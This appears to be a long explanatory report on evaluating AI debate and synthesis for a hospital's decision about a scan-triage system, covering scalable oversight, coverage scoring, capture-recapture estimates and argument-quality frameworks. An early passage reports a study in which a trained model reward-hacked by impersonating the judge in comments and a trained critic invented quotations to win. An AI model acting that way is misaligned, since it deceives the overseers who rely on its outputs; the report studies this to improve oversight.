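In a later update with mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability. Weaker judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreements step by step towards a consensus. With the weakest judge, this procedure beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but with two stronger judges it did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points. The hospital therefore has a reason to use the strongest model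 it can get as its synthesiser, even if cheaper ones argue the sides.

### Does training make debaters honest or just persuasive?

The debaters so far were mostly models that had not been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about a text that the judge could not see. In that setting, training the debaters to win raised the accuracy of the judge, also a model, by four percentage points.

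In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied how debate training affects a model's answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

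The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge, a failure called *reward hacking*. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain over the baseline is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

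Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating them, so by late in training it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of a problem. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 50–150 words.

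The training therefore slowed the judge's decline without improving the judge. This let the solver keep learning mathematics for longer, while the critic picked up persuasive tricks. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic only for leading the judge to the right verdict, but that critic improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely.

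It is also unclear whether critics need training. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques for each problem and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding an ordinary critic raised accuracy on coding problems and visual puzzles more than giving the solver a similar number of extra tokens did. On formal proofs, the extra tokens helped more than the critic did. Selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing, although 28 problems are too few to detect a small effect.

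### From picking a winner to understanding a choice

These experiments test whether a judge can pick the true answer. Instructions that help with that can also lead a critic to leave out things a choice depends on. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to find the single error that would change the outcome, to avoid all minor issues, and to stop once it had made its point. A critic following those instructions might tell the hospital that no doctor is free at night and never mention the misplaced scans.

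Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges learn anything beyond the verdict. After some debates, they asked people about a different fact on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People answered 58.4% of these questions correctly, about the same as when the question matched the debate, but the result could be due to chance. Even a clearly better score would show only that people had learned related facts, not that they could name the assumptions behind an answer.

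The idea of stability applies better here. The case for switching on now is unstable if it fails when no doctor is free at night. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an opponent could win by pointing that out. The hospital shouldn't reject the option for that reason, because it can check the rota. But asking whether the recommendation would still hold if a claim were false can help the synthesiser find the assumptions to list.

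Debates are harder to judge when the disagreement is about values. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no objective answer exists. If the hospital's debaters disagree only about values, there may be no lie for either to expose.

The hospital should also tell the synthesiser to check every disputed claim against the brief and to mark those it could not check. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate did not help judges that summarised the critic's objections without checking them, and much of a synthesiser's work is summarising.

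Finally, the judges in these experiments read both sides, but a board that receives only the synthesis reads one text by one author. However good the debate was, the board then relies on a single adviser, and if the synthesiser leaves out an objection, no opponent will raise it. The hospital could reduce this risk by attaching the best case for the losing option in the debater's own words.

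## How can coverage be measured?

A board that reads only the synthesis cannot tell which considerations are missing from it. To find out, an evaluator compares the text with a reference list:

1. Split every text into single considerations. "Faster, but untested on our machines" contains two.
2. Merge duplicates, so that a point counts once even if a debater repeats it in three messages.
3. Build the reference list from several sources and keep only the sound points.
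4. Match the points in each text to the points on the list.
5. Calculate two scores, coverage (the share of the list that the text raises) and precision:

precision = sound points in the text ÷ all points in the text

Researchers often call the coverage score *recall*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can look broader just by generating more views, including unsupported ones, so recall needs to be measured alongside precision. A text with a hundred objections might cover the whole list, but the board would have to pick out the ten good ones.

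Matching also needs rules, because a vague sentence can seem to cover many reference points. *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (2024) lets each generated point match only one reference point. Under that rule, "there are safety risks" could not count as covering both the misplaced scans and the untested machines. The paper also requires a generated point to concern the same aspect as the reference point it matches, so an argument that never mentions side effects does not match the key point that vaccines have them. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) allows half a point for partial coverage. A synthesis that mentioned "staffing at night", but not that a doctor has to be free to act on a report, would earn half a point.

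### A worked example

Suppose a panel of hospital staff lists eight considerations and the debate raises six sound ones, four of which are already on the panel's list. The reference list then has 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 considerations. The hospital also scores a single pass, three pooled independent samples and the debate's synthesis. The table uses invented data, and an asterisk marks a consideration that could change the decision.

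| Consideration | Panel | Single pass | Three samples | Debate | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read urgent scans sooner | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| No doctor may be free at night to act on a report* | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| A dangerous scan may drop to the bottom of the queue* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Accuracy at other hospitals may not carry over | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Radiologists may read low-ranked scans less carefully | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
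| Staff need a fallback if the system fails overnight | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Two night radiologists leave in the spring* | ✓ | | | | |
| Nobody has decided who answers for a wrongly ranked scan | ✓ | | | | |
| Six months may bring too few dangerous scans to measure the error rate* | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| A nightly check of the bottom of the queue could catch misplaced scans* | | | | ✓ | |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **5** |

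The debate covers 60% of the list, but its synthesis covers only 50% because it drops the nightly check. Scoring both texts shows that the loss happened during synthesis. The three pooled samples also cover 50%, so by this measure the board would have received just as many considerations without a debate.

The debate also made three unsound points. Its precision is therefore 6 out of 9, or 67%.

In a plain count, a fallback plan counts the same as the missing night doctor. If the five marked considerations count double, the list is worth 15 points. The single pass then scores 5 (33%), the three samples 6 (40%), the debate 10 (67%) and the synthesis 8 (53%), which puts the synthesis ahead of the samples. The panel should assign the marks before anybody sees the scores, because the marks can change the ranking. For each consideration, panel members can ask whether learning that it was true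 or false would change their recommendation.

### Who should write the list

The same texts score very differently against other lists:

| Reference list | Single pass | Three samples | Debate | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's 8 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| The debate's 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| The combined 10 | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

If the list is drawn from the debate itself, the debate gets a perfect score no matter what it missed. If the list comes from the panel, the debate gets no credit for two sound considerations that the panel overlooked. Its precision would also fall to 4 out of 9 if the evaluator treated every unmatched point as wrong. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged most of the AI reviewers' unmatched criticisms correct, so an evaluator should check such points before rejecting them.

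The combined list is fairer only if every method can add its sound points to it. Here the single pass and the samples had nothing to add. The hospital should also report the scores against the panel's list. If the debate wins only on the combined list, its lead comes from the points it supplied, and the board can judge how much those are worth.

A language model is also a poor choice for writing the whole list, even if it is not the model under test. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 out of 1 for judging and 0.67 for listing. The models also detected a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one.

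Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering closed the gap on the word lists, because it could apply the rule to each word in turn. The hospital has no such rule for generating every consideration that matters. Writing tests for computer programs also lacks such a rule, and on that task reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1. This suggests that people should be mainly responsible for completing the list, while a model checks whether each item appears in a text.

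Tests of search systems support the same division of labour. In the *nugget* method, an evaluator lists the facts that a good answer should contain, then checks which of them the answer being evaluated includes. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that results agreed better with fully manual evaluation when only the check was automated than when both steps were. Having people edit a model's draft list did not noticeably improve the agreement.

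Lists written by people also need checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Established datasets can have similar problems. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026), two model judges graded the key points in a dataset of arguments. They gave the original version 8.5 and 9.5 out of 20, and a re-annotated version more than 19.

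For the hospital, a reasonable panel would include a radiologist, a night-shift doctor, a manager and a patient. Each would write a list alone before seeing any model's output, since a fluent synthesis could influence what they think of. Someone could then add points from other hospitals' incident reports and from every method under test, and merge duplicates without knowing where each point came from.

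### Lists built from public opinion

Researchers have built reference lists of viewpoints on contested public questions by asking large numbers of people. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States to build the benchmark OvertonBench (*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 2025). Each person wrote an opinion on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating of its answer was at least 4 out of 5.

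The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Pooling the eight models' answers, so that a viewpoint counted as covered if any model covered it, raised the figure to 68.7%, but almost a third of the viewpoints were still missing.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a score that weights each viewpoint by how many people hold it. Their gun-control question had six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most common viewpoint, held by 61% of people, and another held by 5% would get an unweighted score of 33% and a weighted score of 66%. Weighting by popularity makes sense for a survey, but it would mislead the hospital, where a single night-shift doctor may know the decisive fact.

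A balanced tone doesn't guarantee coverage either. On the seven models and 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with a study of political slant, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). A bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented by an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer includes their reasons. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* comes closer to counting reasons. Its method, PluralEval, splits a crowd's responses into non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, so the hospital should ask the model its question without saying which option the board prefers.

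Any coverage score also needs a human benchmark. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) sets aside some human-written book reviews to compare with the models' reviews. The hospital could likewise convene a second panel and score its list against the first panel's. If the second panel covered only half of the first panel's points, a debate that also covered half would have matched a human panel's coverage, even though its score looks low.

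### Can a model judge spot what is missing?

It would take less work to give a model the brief and the synthesis and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this approach on clinical notes, which AI systems now draft from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one flaw. They deleted a fact supported by the transcript from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. A model judge read the transcript with each note separately. A judge that could not tell the notes apart would rate the flawed one lower in half of the pairs, counting each tie as half a pair.

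The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with an omission. The judges were close to guessing about omissions even though the test allowed a comparison with a complete note, whereas in practice a judge has only one note to assess. Of the versions that gave a score, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones.

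Rewording the prompt, asking eight times and using software to search for a better prompt did not produce usable detection of omissions. Fox and colleagues explain that the judge can check an added claim against the transcript, but an omission leaves nothing in the note to point to.

Performance improved when the researchers replaced the search for omissions with a separate check for each fact. A model first listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The judge then decided whether the note contained each fact. The table compares this method with two simpler ones on 131 pairs held back for testing.

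| What the judge did | Omission pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gave the note one overall score | 57.0% |
| Read a list of facts, then gave one overall score | 63.4% |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact | 78.6% |

About a third of the improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from judging each item separately. For the hospital, this means asking a separate question about each item, such as "Does the synthesis mention that two radiologists leave in the spring?", instead of asking how complete the synthesis is.

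How an evaluator combines the verdicts also matters. Complete notes had an average coverage score of 95.3%, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average. Fox and colleagues caught more omissions by flagging any note that lacked a critical fact. On the held-back notes, this rule caught 20.6% of those with an omission, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. The hospital should therefore report a synthesis's percentage score together with a list of the important considerations it lacks.

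Evaluators need a written rule for what counts as critical. Two models that graded the importance of details without a written rule agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two other models that used one reached 0.66.

Even the improved methods missed most omissions. Over the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and check them itself caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, once the model had enough room to reason. On real notes from commercial products, the rule flagged about half of the notes with a known omission, but also 22.4% of the notes that a review panel had cleared. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of those products, concludes that finding such failures is still mainly a human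 reviewer's job.

The rule caught none of the 57 notes in which the deleted fact still appeared in full elsewhere. An omission from a synthesis can go undetected in the same way if the synthesis mentions the night rota in passing but leaves it out of the assumptions. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately, though they have not tested this.

The hospital also faces a harder problem than these judges did. Every fact that Fox and colleagues deleted was in the transcript, so a model could find it there. If the brief never mentions the radiologists who are leaving, no list drawn from the brief will include them.

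### Planting considerations in the brief

An evaluator can avoid some of the uncertainty about the reference list by planting a consideration and checking whether the debate finds it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the study that inserted errors into 30 papers, is a good model for this test. AI systems wrote the 357 errors. Each paper had three altered copies, and each copy normally contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each of three levels, from subtle to blatant. The AI reviewers also read a clean copy, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

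Three models from different companies decided by majority vote whether a review had found each error. They agreed closely (correlations of 0.90 to 0.93) because they had a description of what to look for. Models that judged whether other complaints about the clean papers were justified agreed much less (0.32 to 0.58). Checking a text against a known list is evidently easier to delegate to models than deciding whether a new point is sound.

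One of the researchers also made 132 of the matching decisions for one paper without knowing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected. For the same reason, the hospital should have a person check a sample of its matches.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Imitation* how to grade the importance of a planted item. They used a model to map the claims and evidence in 257 papers, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from each paper's main claims. The AI reviewers found fewer of the contradictions that were further from the main claims. In the hospital's brief, "no doctor is on duty after midnight" bears directly on whether faster reports lead to faster treatment. "The duty doctor also covers the emergency department on Fridays" is a step further away, so a debater has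 to work out why it matters.

A planted item can stand out more than a real one. People who read 50 of the contradictions thought that 34% did not flow with the surrounding text, which may make those contradictions easier to find. The hospital's planted facts should look like ordinary entries in the rota or the test results.

The hospital could prepare two versions of its brief, one whose rota lists a doctor all night and one whose rota lists none after midnight. If the debaters warn about a missing doctor in both cases, they are repeating a stock objection. If they do so only in the second, they have probably used the rota. A third version could omit the rota, to see whether any instance asks for it. This is likely to be the hardest test, since all seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were deletions.

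### Estimating what everyone missed

Planted items only test for considerations that the evaluator already knows about. *Capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, compares two incomplete samples and can give a rough estimate of how many considerations nobody has found. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) applies the method to the knowledge base Wikidata and describes earlier work that used it on lists written by crowds, such as a list of all ice cream flavours.

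In the hospital's example, the debate found four of the panel's eight considerations, or half. If it also found half of all the considerations that exist, its six sound points imply a total of 12:

estimated total = panel's points × debate's points ÷ shared points = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The reference list has ten considerations, so about two remain unseen, but the estimate is very uncertain with numbers this small. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of (9 × 7 ÷ 5) − 1 = 11.6, and the usual 95% interval around that figure reaches about 15. The data are therefore compatible with zero to about five unseen considerations.

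A single matching mistake can change the result just as much. If the evaluator overlooks one of the four matches, the list appears to have 11 considerations and the estimated total rises to 16. If the evaluator wrongly matches a fifth pair, the list shrinks to nine and the estimated total falls to 9.6. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) reports this problem in a comparison of two databases of restaurants, cafes and bars. Strict matching by name had made the estimate unusable, and a check of 120 supposedly unmatched entries found that a third had a match.

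Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they make the estimate too low. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a consideration more likely to be on the other. Suppose 20 considerations matter, but neither the panel nor the debate could find eight of them. Of the other 12, the panel finds eight and the debate finds six, with four on both lists. The estimate is then 12 instead of 20.

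The planted errors in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* show how large this bias can be, because the true total is known. In the astrophysics papers, two of the best systems found 70.6% and 61.0% of the 177 errors. Their successes had a correlation of 0.27, which is fairly low for that study. From these figures, the two systems together must have found about 146 errors and missed 31. Capture-recapture would have estimated a total of about 155 errors, with only nine missed.

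The estimate may give no sign of the problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. When simulated logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number in 95% of trials. Theodoro then made losses a fifth more likely for actions that one of the three logs could not record at all. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, but it was barely wider.

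A different kind of source can help. In a live test, Theodoro's intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs when they relied on two activity logs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269. So the hospital should compare its debate with a human panel or incident records rather than with a second debate between instances of the same model. Even then, it should treat 12 as a low estimate.

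Repeated answers from one model can seem complete when they are not. In *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six AI configurations 50 questions about buying products, repeating each question 15 times. Ten answers typically contained about 90% or more of the names found across all 15 combined. Żatuchin warns that this percentage does not show how complete the combined set is.

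*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many distinct outputs a model could still produce, using a method developed for counting unseen species. The hospital could use such an estimate to decide when further samples from the same model are no longer worth paying for, but the estimate would not count considerations that the model never raises.

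## How can the soundness of the arguments be judged?

To judge the soundness of each argument in the synthesis, an evaluator has to check separately whether its premises are true, whether they support its conclusion, and whether it answers the strongest reply. Each of the invented arguments below fails only one of these checks.

| Argument in the synthesis | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| The system misplaces only one dangerous scan in 500, so the risk is small. | The premise is false. The test report gives one in 50. |
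| The system was accurate at another hospital, so it will be accurate here. | The premise is true but gives too little support, because this hospital has different machines and patients. |
| Urgent scans wait too long and the system shortens the wait, so the hospital should switch it on now. | The premises are true and count in favour, but the argument never answers the objection that a dangerous scan may drop to the bottom of the queue. |

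### What makes an argument good

In formal logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that must follow from them. Arguments about real decisions seldom meet this standard, because new information can defeat most of them. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, therefore use a weaker standard from the theory of argument, *cogency*. A cogent argument meets three conditions:

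- *Acceptability*: each premise is rationally worthy of belief.
- *Relevance*: each premise contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- *Sufficiency*: together, the premises give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

Acceptability replaces truth as the standard for premises because people often cannot establish the truth. The hospital can look up whether a doctor is on the rota, so it should insist that a premise about the rota be true. It can only ask whether an estimate of the number of dangerous scans in the next six months is reasonable, because it can't look that number up.

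Wachsmuth and colleagues reviewed existing theories and collected 15 dimensions of argument quality. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three groups.

| Main dimension | What it means | Its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | The premises give good reason to accept the conclusion | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Effectiveness | The text persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
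| Reasonableness | The text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the argumentation as a whole |

A text has *global sufficiency*, or sufficiency as a whole, if it adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one can anticipate. The definition covers only these because there may be infinitely many possible objections.

People seldom meet this condition without prompting. Three raters scored 304 arguments from online debate sites on every dimension, using a scale of 1 to 3. For global sufficiency, 231 arguments got the lowest score and only one got the highest. It opposed a ban on plastic water bottles and answered the obvious objection about waste by pointing to compostable bottles. The arguments did much better on the relevance of their premises, where 124 got the top score. The low sufficiency scores support giving the hospital's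 debaters a rebuttal step and checking that the synthesis keeps their answers to objections.

Soundness is hard to judge separately from persuasiveness. In the same scores, cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81. Sound arguments may persuade people, but raters may also overestimate the logic of a persuasive text. Raters also agreed only modestly. Even for the two who agreed most on each dimension, agreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across dimensions (0 is chance), and it was 0.27 for global sufficiency. The hospital will get more dependable results if someone checks each premise against the records before anyone grades the whole argument.

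### Questions that fit the type of argument

An evaluator who has to invent objections may fall back on stock ones. Argumentation theory offers a more systematic method. Walton, Reed and Macagno catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called *argumentation schemes*, and matched each with *critical questions* about where that pattern tends to fail. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing AI agents' reasoning, puts the number of schemes at about sixty. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate such questions, describes the questions as a way to judge an argument by "unmasking the assumptions held by the premises". The table applies typical questions to the hospital.

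| Type of argument | Hospital example | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|
| From consequences | Switching on now will get patients treated sooner. | How likely is this result? What else has to happen first? What bad results might follow? |
| From analogy | The system worked at another hospital, so it will work here. | Did it really work there? Do the hospitals differ in a way that matters? |
| From a goal to an action | The hospital wants to know the error rate, so it should run a trial. | Would a trial reveal it? Could the hospital find out faster, for example from old scans? |

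*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) turns this into a test. The evaluator identifies the scheme a model has used, asks it that scheme's critical questions, and scores its replies. The model's choice of argument therefore determines which objections it has to answer. An evaluator could test the hospital's debaters this way before the synthesis, or the synthesiser afterwards.

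*TRACE* scores an argument by the share of applicable questions the debater answers. That score can mislead, because a debater might answer four minor questions and fail the one that matters. *TRACE* therefore also records which questions the debater dodged and which defeat the argument outright. Someone still has to check whether the answers are true. A debater who says the two hospitals use the same machines has answered the question about differences, but may be wrong.

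### Which arguments survive

A debate produces many arguments that attack one another, so an evaluator also needs a way to work out which are left standing. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a simple mathematical account of this, now known as *abstract argumentation*. It represents a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. Suppose the hospital's debate contains three:

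- **A**: The hospital should start sorting scans now, because this cuts delays.
- **B**: Night staff would then have no fallback if the system failed. (B attacks A.)
- **C**: A radiologist stays on call all night. (C attacks B.)

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. To find the arguments that even a cautious reader should accept, start with the empty set, add every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until nothing changes:

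∅ → {C} → {A, C} → {A, C}

C enters the set first because nothing attacks it. A enters next because C attacks A's only attacker. B never enters, because nothing in the set attacks C. The result, {A, C}, is the *grounded extension*.

A and C survive, but only if C is true. Dung's theory treats an argument as something "whose role is solely determined by its relations to other arguments", and ignores what is inside it. Suppose somebody reads the rota and adds a fourth argument, D, that the hospital has no radiologist on call after midnight. D attacks C, and the calculation becomes

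∅ → {D} → {B, D} → {B, D}.

One line of the rota reversed the verdict on A. Abstract argumentation therefore helps with checking replies, but the evaluator has to check the premises and their support separately.

Dung sums up the idea with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". This is a problem for any debate with a fixed number of rounds, because nobody can attack the claims in the final messages. In the hospital's schedule, both debaters write their last rebuttals at the same time, so a false claim in either would go unanswered. The synthesiser should treat new claims from the last round as unchecked, even though they count as undefeated in the graph.

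The method can also fail to give an answer. If the case for switching on now and the case for a trial attack each other, and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines *preferred extensions*, the largest sets of arguments that contain no conflict and defend all their members. Here there are two, one for each case, and the theory gives no reason to choose between them.

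### Attacks of different strength

Adding weights can break such ties. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a family choosing a house. One argument for buying is that the house is affordable, large enough and in a good location. The argument against is that it has subsidence, which would be prohibitively expensive to fix. The two arguments attack each other, so the unweighted method accepts neither, although the argument against buying is plainly stronger.

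Dunne and colleagues give each attack a weight that reflects how reluctant one would be to ignore it. They then set an *inconsistency budget*, the total weight of attacks that the evaluator may ignore. As an invented example, suppose the case for a trial attacks the case for switching on now with a weight of 5, and the reverse attack has a weight of 2. With a budget of 0, neither case survives. With a budget of 2, the evaluator can ignore the weaker attack, and the case for a trial survives. The case for switching on now would need a budget of at least 5. Solutions with smaller budgets are better, so the evaluator favors the case for a trial.

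Dunne and colleagues also describe systems in which whether one argument's attack on another succeeds depends on the values the two arguments promote. Some arguments survive however people rank those values, so board members with different priorities could still agree on them.

Systems that use language models usually give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it. One common formula, *DF-QuAD*, starts from a base strength, which is how convincing the argument is before anyone considers the others. If an argument has attackers but no supporters, its final strength is

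base strength × (1 − *w*₁*s*₁) × (1 − *w*₂*s*₂) × …

where *s* is the final strength of each attacker and *w* is the weight of its attack. Supporters push the strength towards 1 in a similar way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A, B and C have base strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and every attack has a weight of 1. C reduces B to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and B then reduces A to 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.52. If the hospital doubts that a radiologist stays on call and lowers C to 0.2, B ends at 0.56 and A falls to 0.26. Systems of this kind usually accept a claim at 0.5 or above, so the recommendation depends on C.

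The calculation is most useful to the hospital for showing which claim most needs checking. The board can find that claim by changing one strength at a time. The final figure of 0.52 means little by itself, because it is only as reliable as the guesses that went into it.

### Graphs built by language models

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models build these graphs. In their method, ArgLLM, a model generates arguments for and against a claim and estimates their strengths, and a formula then calculates the verdict from the graph. A reader can therefore trace the verdict to particular arguments and dispute them. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) adds an interface where people can change the graph and have the system revise its assessment. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable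 Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) builds reusable graphs from policy documents, one for each option, and applies them to individual cases, so correcting a graph can also affect later cases.

A verdict that can be disputed may still be wrong. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) compared several methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates. They also introduced Qnt-Arg, in which instances of a model write arguments from the viewpoints of the debate's actual speakers. Qnt-Arg takes the claim's starting strength from a *decision model*, which returns a score for each possible answer instead of text.

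| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.6 |
| Language model answering directly | 74.4 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 76.4 |
| Decision model answering directly | 77.0 |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.4 |

ArgLLM did about ten points worse than asking the model directly. Qnt-Arg did best, but much of its advantage came from the decision model. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5 instead of the decision model's score, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as asking directly. The graph helped most when the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

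The formula itself seems to help. When Han and colleagues gave a language model the same graph, strengths and starting score as the formula and asked for a verdict, the model was right 75.1% of the time, 3.3 percentage points less than the formula. A synthesiser may also combine arguments less consistently than a fixed calculation would.

The questions were about which side won a debate, whether a reply changed someone's mind, how a court ruled, or what Wikipedia's editors decided about an article. None of these outcomes measures soundness directly. In one example, the graph correctly predicted that the side for allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport would gain more audience support. An unsound argument can win over an audience, so a system could score well by recognising what persuades people.

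Han and colleagues' tests on fact-checking are closer to what the hospital needs. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article under it said the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. A language model that read all the evidence answered yes. In the graph version, a decision model rated the article's text as more credible than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the text defeated the headline. The language model then read the same evidence with these results and correctly answered no.

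Across three fact-checking datasets, using this method only when the graph rejected some evidence raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points over a model that read the evidence without a graph. The gain was small partly because the evidence seldom conflicted. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the graph accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases. ArgRAG, an earlier graph system, scored 3 to 16 points lower than the model without a graph. The hospital could use a graph to show the board how the arguments depend on each other, but it has little reason to base the decision on the graph's output.

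### Do model judges agree with experts?

A hospital that runs many debates cannot have radiologists grade every argument, so it may want a model to grade some of them. The best recent evidence on soundness comes from peer review. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) call a reviewer's point *sound* if it relies on correct premises, and *substantive* if it raises at least a moderate concern that one of the paper's main claims or its central evidence may not hold. The distinction is useful because a complaint about a misprint can be sound without being substantive, and an alarming objection can rest on a misreading.

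When GPT-5.4 and three experts graded the same 226 points about seven machine learning papers, the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. For soundness, the average correlation was 0.654 between the model and each expert, and 0.640 between experts. For how serious a point was, the correlations were 0.563 and 0.557. But the experts agreed only moderately, so matching their level of agreement doesn't show that the model's grades are correct, and seven papers from one field are a narrow test.

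Ryu and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to grade about 23,000 points, 62% of them written by people and the rest by a model. It graded 45% as unsound, 28% as sound but not substantive, and 27% as both sound and substantive. If arguments about the hospital are similar, a long list of objections will contain many that the board should not rely on.

They also trained a small model, PaperCritic, to write reviews, with rewards for points that were sound, substantive and on a reference list. By GPT-5.4's grading, 47.4% of its points were both sound and substantive, and it covered 51.4% of the list. When they removed the reward for soundness, coverage stayed about the same (53.0%), but the share of points that were both sound and substantive fell to 13.1%, a drop that a coverage score alone would not have shown.

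Changing the grader can alter the results considerably. Claude Opus 5 covered 73.8% of the reference points with GPT-5.4 as the grader, but 54.2% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. PaperCritic had the best overall score with both graders, so the top rank was more stable than the individual scores.

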